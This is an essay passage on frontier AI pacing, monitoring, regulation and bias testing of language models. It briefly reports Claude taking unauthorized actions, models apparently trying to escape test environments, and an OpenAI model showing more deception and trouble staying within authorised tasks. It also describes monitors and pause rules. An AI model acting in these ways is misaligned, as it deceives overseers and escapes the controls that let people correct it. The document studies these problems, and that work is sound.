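In OpenAI's new monitoring system, detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the flagged activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. A benefits office that monitors its software for bias could adopt a similar rule, even if it needed a longer deadline, and suspend the software unless someone can explain a widening gap between groups within a set time.

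Anthropic paused some AI training in the summer after Claude took unauthorized actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Anthropic also built a tool that stops a task when a model seems to be trying to escape its test environment, according to Fortune (2026).

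OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*), after internal tests found that it fell short of the company's standards for safety and alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. These are tendencies, whereas the framework's categories are capabilities. The episode is good evidence that a developer can withhold a finished product over measured behaviour. Bias is also a tendency, so a limit on it would require the same kind of decision.

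Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve the security of its files and the quality of its alignment. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He added that no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company was pausing general releases to let safety and security measures keep up.

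The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities very little. Its model of AI progress gives a median postponement of two to three days, though Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, suspects that this is slightly too low. The effect is this small because the company's other research continues during the delay.

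Lifland expects more from another of Amodei's measures, a trial rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making models more capable. If the company followed the rule throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the resulting delay to superintelligence at 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their figure doesn't independently confirm Lifland's estimates.

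These forecasts measure only time gained. If Anthropic used the six weeks to make its files much harder to steal, the delay had a benefit beyond the three days gained. Outsiders can't easily check whether it did, or whether the company gave anything up by pausing. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages anyway.

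### The dispute over perplexity

A developer that wants to slow down at a certain level of capability needs a way to measure it. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The calculation starts from the probability p that the model gave to each word fragment that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(p)

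perplexity = e^loss

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. A model that always gave the right fragment of text a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely options. Under the proposal by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, developers would agree on a first limit and not go past it until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

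Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that falls steadily as models improve, and OpenAI has tracked it since at least 2019. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one measure of capability. He also quotes a staff member of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who prefers it to measuring computing power because much recent progress has come from using that power more efficiently.

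Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's loss figures and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index that Kaplan used. He expects that developers who capped only loss would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so the two companies' scores can't be compared.

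Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of those models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held at the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, especially if a cap pushed developers to work harder on everything else.

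Kaplan's argument against using perplexity as the only limit is the stronger one, though his figures don't rule it out as one measure among several. His reply also proposes outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a check that OpenAI's essays lack. Neither the loss nor the capability index helps with bias, however. A model can predict text better than its predecessor and still rank equally good job applicants by their names.

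### Capability or use as the trigger

Capability thresholds suit dangers that can arise from a single misuse. If a model can help someone build a weapon, it would be reckless to wait and see how many people use it before adding safeguards. Harm from biased decisions, however, adds up one person at a time, so the total depends on where an organisation uses the model and how many people those decisions affect.

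Suppose a benefits office uses a simple scoring formula whose false positive rate is five percentage points higher for Group B than for Group A. A developer is testing in its laboratory a far more capable model with half that gap. Later, eight offices of the same size adopt the new model. The table shows how many honest Group B claimants are flagged each year because of the gap.

| System | Gap | Correct Group B claims a year | Extra people wrongly flagged |
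|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula in one office | 5 points | 10,000 | 500 |
| Capable model in the laboratory | 2.5 points | 0 | 0 |
| The same capable model in eight offices | 2.5 points | 80,000 | 2,000 |

A capability threshold would direct attention to the laboratory and miss the formula, even though only the formula affects anyone's rent. The same is true in real cases, since the models that Amsterdam and pymetrics used would fall far below any threshold at Anthropic or OpenAI.

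Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that people hand more decisions to more capable models. The benefits office, for example, might let a language model decide claims, where its formula only sorted them. One good general-purpose model could also replace dozens of separate systems, so that a single fault would affect all the tasks they used to handle. In the benefits office example, the more capable model is fairer per claim but wrongly flags four times as many people.

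That is a strong reason to watch capable models, and exempting them because they make fewer errors would be a mistake. But in the last two rows, the number of people harmed rose from zero to 2,000 because the offices adopted the model, while its ability stayed the same. A lower price or a new supply contract could have the same effect. Capability is at best an early warning of wider use. Use is easier to define than a doubling of AI progress, since an office can count the cases a model handles and note when it moves from advising staff to deciding alone. Canada's impact levels already depend more on the decision being made than on how sophisticated the software is.

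Anthropic's policy partly ties safeguards to how a model is used. Its list of thresholds is headed "Capability or usage threshold", and the one for sabotage applies to systems that people rely on heavily and give access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects that this threshold may one day cover AI used inside governments. A similar threshold for discrimination could impose new duties once a model influences a set number of decisions about jobs, loans or benefits. The main duty to count those decisions would have to fall on the customers who deploy the model, because the developer can count their requests but often can't tell what they decide with the answers.

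### What the law requires of frontier developers

Company frameworks helped shape the laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. California's Senate Bill 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. They can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state can hold a company to its framework, but it has less to enforce if the framework is vague, and the company chooses most of the content.

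New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027, and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

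All three laws start from computing power, which is easier to measure than ability or use, but they differ in which harms they cover. California defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, so thousands of unfair refusals of credit would not normally qualify. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights, which could cover discrimination by a widely used model, though here too the Act sets no limit on the gap between groups.

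Amodei wants a US federal law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. The law would also limit how fast AI can speed up its own development and control the pace of progress in frontier AI. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also thinks AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law.

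## Bias tests across versions of general-purpose models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 that tested many models, or successive versions of one, found no steady decline in bias as models improved. Some gaps have disappeared or reversed and others have persisted, and a model can favour a group in one test and disadvantage it in another. The lack of a threshold for bias at Anthropic and OpenAI therefore matters more than it would if bias declined steadily.

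### How a paired test works

In a paired test, a researcher gives a model two CVs or case files that differ in one detail, such as whether the name is one that Americans tend to associate with white or with Black people. The researcher records both answers, repeats this with many pairs and compares the totals. Researchers tested human employers in the same way by sending invented applications to American firms.

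Suppose a researcher asks a model which applicants to interview in 1,000 such pairs.

| The model's answers | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Yes to both | 400 |
| No to both | 540 |
| Yes only to the white-sounding name | 40 |
| Yes only to the Black-sounding name | 20 |

The model accepts 440 applicants with white-sounding names and 420 with Black-sounding names, a gap of two percentage points. Pairs with matching answers don't affect the gap, which is (40 − 20) ÷ 1,000. If names had no effect on average, the other 60 pairs would split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur by chance in about one in 70 tests.

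The impact ratio here is 0.42 ÷ 0.44, or 0.95, so the model easily satisfies the four-fifths rule even though it treats identical people differently. A paired test can also miss what an ordinary bias audit finds. Swapping names would not have revealed the racial gaps at pymetrics, whose models used only data on how people played games. The test measures only the effect of the detail that the researcher changes, so it leaves out everything else that differs between real groups of applicants, such as career breaks or experience with timed games.

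### Fourteen models, the same applicants

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested 14 models, released between 2023 and 2026, on the same 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for 6,006 real entry-level jobs. Each model had to decide yes or no on a phone interview. A second test, on 13 of the models, compared men with women in 48,048 pairs. The table shows results for seven of the models. A positive gap means the model favoured white applicants or men.

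| Model | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) | Black–white pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 (not significant) | −0.53 | 3.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | −0.41 | 4.1% |
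| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, which gives the gap of 2.12 points. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black applicants and four showed no significant gap. Ten of the 12 later models tested for sex bias favoured women.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train old prejudices out of models first overcorrected and then settled near neutral. This fits the results for the three OpenAI models, but the study did not examine how the models were trained. The evidence for the reversal also comes from a single 2023 model, which accepted 91% of applicants, a rate no real employer would match. Most of the 14 models tested are small or cheap, so the results may not hold for the strongest ones.

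GPT-5.4-mini's average gap was close to zero, but the last column shows that its answer differed within a pair more often than GPT-3.5-turbo's did. The differences nearly cancelled out, with 871 in one direction and 904 in the other. A small average gap doesn't help an applicant who is rejected under one name but would be accepted under another. Some of these differences may be noise, since a model can give different answers to the same request. Researchers could measure the noise by submitting identical CVs twice, or by swapping one white-sounding name for another.

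A gap of the same size also produces a lower impact ratio when the acceptance rate is lower. All 14 race gaps would satisfy the four-fifths rule. The largest sex gap, 5.80 points in favour of women for Claude 3 Haiku, probably would not. That model accepted about 25% of applicants, which implies rates of roughly 22% for men and 28% for women and an impact ratio of 0.79.

### A different question or a longer prompt

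GPT-4o-mini accepted women more often than men in that test. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked the same model what applicants were likely to earn, and its estimates averaged $899 higher for men.

Keita and colleagues turned each of 2,484 anonymous CVs into 12 versions, for two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same jobs, education and skills. They ran every version through five older models, once with the model acting as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was 1% to 2.8% higher for men. Differences by race were less consistent. The male and female versions also contained different descriptions, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. When the researchers separated the effect of these descriptions from that of the name,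 title and pronouns on 300 CVs, the name, title and pronouns explained between a third and three fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect. The salary bias therefore seems real but smaller than the overall gap. An employer that used one model to choose interviewees and suggest starting pay could disadvantage men at the first step and women at the second.

Adding ordinary details to a prompt can affect measured bias more than changing the question does. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), models told not to discriminate showed almost no bias in a simple paired test. The researchers then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each showed a racial gap of 6 to 9 points when the details were about Meta. Across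 all models and prompts, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black applicants and women.

The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gap, but the gap remained when they deleted that language. Asking models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. The explanations did not help detect it. In 63 cases, Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision when only the applicant's race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

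Gao and colleagues gave the models the employer's name and the job title but no job description or information about company culture, so the small gaps they found may understate the gaps the same models would produce in an employer's own system.

### Dialect

Dialect is harder to test than names, which are the easiest thing for researchers to swap and probably for developers to train against. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave tweets in African American English and Standard American English, including pairs with the same meaning, to 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-4. The prompts never mentioned race.

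In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in Standard American English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 22.8% of those who wrote in Standard American English. Larger models expressed less prejudice when asked openly about African Americans but more in response to dialect. Training on human feedback improved what models wrote about African Americans but had no clear effect on the dialect bias. Hofmann and colleagues feared that developers would mistake the improvement in open statements for a solution.

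Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three newer models, all from 2024, rate 2,019 pairs of equivalent tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. All three still generally rated the African American English versions worse. The gap grew when the models compared the two tweets side by side, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. This is a concern for any employer that has a model rank applicants against each other. Naming the dialect in the prompt often widened the gap in these comparisons, whereas the older models had been more favourable when race was stated explicitly.

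*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models and found that all of them rated the dialect as less professional in tone. That judgement may partly reflect conventions about formal writing. The hireability ratings are harder to excuse. Every model rated writers as less hireable when they used the dialect, and the difference was significant in 14 models. Llama 4 Maverick's average hireability score fell from 0.81 to 0.54 for the dialect.

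One cause may be the training method. Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences on African American English than on mainstream English, and often gave African American English lower scores.

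Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names in the study by Gao and colleagues, but it rated cover letters in African American English worse in the study by Kondapally and colleagues. An auditor who tested only names would conclude that the model favours Black applicants and would miss its lower ratings for this dialect.

### Whether more capable models are less biased

*When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026) is the only one of these studies to follow a single company's main models through five generations. Instead of using paired tests, it asked each model to invent 10,000 "diverse user profiles" and measured how strongly names, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation were associated with social class, education, occupation and interests. A score of zero means no association, and the paper classes anything above 1 as very high.

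| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The scores fell for two generations and then rose above their starting level. This is good evidence against assuming steady progress, but a higher score doesn't always mean a more harmful stereotype, because the measure ignores the direction of a difference between groups. For example, the GPT-5 models gave computing jobs to 22% of gay personas and 17% of heterosexual ones, which raises the score even though it reverses a stereotype.

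Other comparisons across models also fail to show improvement. *PowerBench* (2026) measured how often up to 24 models refused requests that would shift power, and found no link between a model's capability and its bias by nationality or language. With so few models, the test could easily have missed a moderate link. The only bias that grew with capability was against AI agents, whose requests the models refused more often than those of humans. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found stronger bias about politicians, countries and companies in larger models, and slightly stronger bias in newer Qwen models than in older ones of the same size. These results don't show how a model would treat a benefit claimant, but they mean that a deployer can't take a higher capability score as a sign of less bias.

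### What developers publish about bias

A deployer might look for the answer in the report that a developer publishes with each new model. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 of these reports and 248 later sources, mostly studies and leaderboards by outsiders. It scored each on seven topics, including bias. A report or source scored 0 if it didn't mention the topic, 1 if it mentioned it only vaguely, 2 if it gave a result without a clear method, and 3 if it gave a result with enough detail to interpret it.

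Release reports averaged 0.77 across the topics, and outside evaluations 2.64. This comparison puts release reports at a disadvantage, because the researchers found outside evaluations by searching for each topic. A study that ignored bias therefore never received a zero for it, while a release report did. On bias, 125 of the 186 release reports (67%) scored zero. The published averages imply that the other 61 averaged about 2.1. Release reports that cover bias therefore do so in fair detail, and the main problem is that two thirds don't cover it at all.

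Google's release reports averaged 2.0 on bias, OpenAI's 1.5 and Anthropic's 1.2, while xAI's scored zero. Outside evaluations of bias in Google's and Anthropic's models averaged 2.8.

Developers have reported less on bias over time. The quarterly figures average about 0.87 for models released in 2023, 0.58 for 2024 and 0.42 for the first half of 2025. The average rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, but that covers only 11 models, and the data end there. New companies that publish little could explain some of the fall, though Reuel and colleagues also saw it within companies. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest. In one of ten interviews with developers' staff, a participant from a for-profit company said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate.

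These scores measure how much a developer disclosed. They don't show whether its tests were sound or what the results were. A company may test for bias without publishing the results, but a deployer can't compare a new version with the old one from a report that omits the figures.

### Why a deployer's assessment ages quickly

Suppose an employer assessed its CV-screening software when it ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, and the supplier then moved to GPT-4o-mini. Based on the figures above, a 2.1-point gap in favour of white applicants would become a 0.6-point gap in favour of Black applicants, and the advantage for men would become an advantage for women. The employer might notice that the software was faster but not that its bias had changed. In New York City, the employer's audit would remain valid until it was a year old.

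A changed prompt can have the same effect without a new model. An instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought back a bias that Karvonen and Marks had seen disappear. A manager with too many interviews might add such an instruction, and few people would consider that a new system.

Tools change the information a model has about people. If the employer lets the model search the web, it may read an applicant's social media posts, and the applicant's dialect can then affect a decision that the employer had tested only on formal CVs. A model that works as an agent also makes several decisions in a row, and small gaps between groups can accumulate. If it passes 90% of one group and 88% of another at each of four steps, and the steps are independent, 66% of the first group and 60% of the second pass all four. The impact ratio falls from 0.98 after one step to 0.91 after four.

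Deployers can at least repeat a paired test cheaply. If names change the answer in 6% of pairs, as they did for GPT-3.5-turbo, about 1,200 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gap, and about 4,700 give the same chance for a one-point gap. An employer could run 1,200 pairs overnight, while a hospital may wait months for enough sepsis cases. The employer should build the pairs from its own forms, run them with its actual prompt and tools, and repeat the test before any of these changes. A contract that lets the employer stay on the old version until the test is finished would make the result useful. The employer would still need to monitor real applicants, with a statistical alarm like those for clinical models, to catch bias that the pairs miss.

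### Measuring models or measuring impacts

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) think that evaluators put too much effort into models and too little into what happens to people. Tests written in English for one population may reveal little about another, and a system can pass all of them and still fail the people it scores. They argue that outcomes are also easier to study, because an outsider can collect data on them without the developer's permission. If developers expect someone to measure the harm, they have a reason to prevent it earlier. Galdon Clavell and Magaard work for Eticas, which carried out the Barcelona audit and would gain from more demand for such audits, but they support their argument with cases.

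One system scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for risk. It achieved 0.94 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks people, where 1 is perfect, but at the threshold staff used, it missed about a quarter of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. Separation was a poor measure of harm, since many mistreated children are never separated. The system also scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month, although its developers had left that age group out of the training data.

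The auditors found these serious failures by using the government's records and details of how the developers had built the model. They probably would not have discovered the missing age group from outcome data alone. The case is a better argument for testing a system on the people it serves than for leaving the model unexamined.

Defenders of model testing can reply that impacts become measurable only after somebody has suffered them. Outsiders can test a model before release only if the developer grants access. Some remedies also depend on the developer. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps in open models to below 2.5 points by finding the internal signals that tracked race and sex, then setting them to a neutral value. The developer of a closed model could make this change once for every customer, but customers who rent the model can't make it themselves.

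The reply justifies requiring developers to run paired tests on each version and publish the counts, but those tests aren't sufficient, because a developer can't try every employer's prompt or see who lost a job or a benefit. Deployers have to collect those outcomes, and frequent updates make that harder. If a benefits office changes models every six months and takes a year to learn which claimants it wrongly refused, its figures will mix the errors of two or three models unless it records which version handled each claim.
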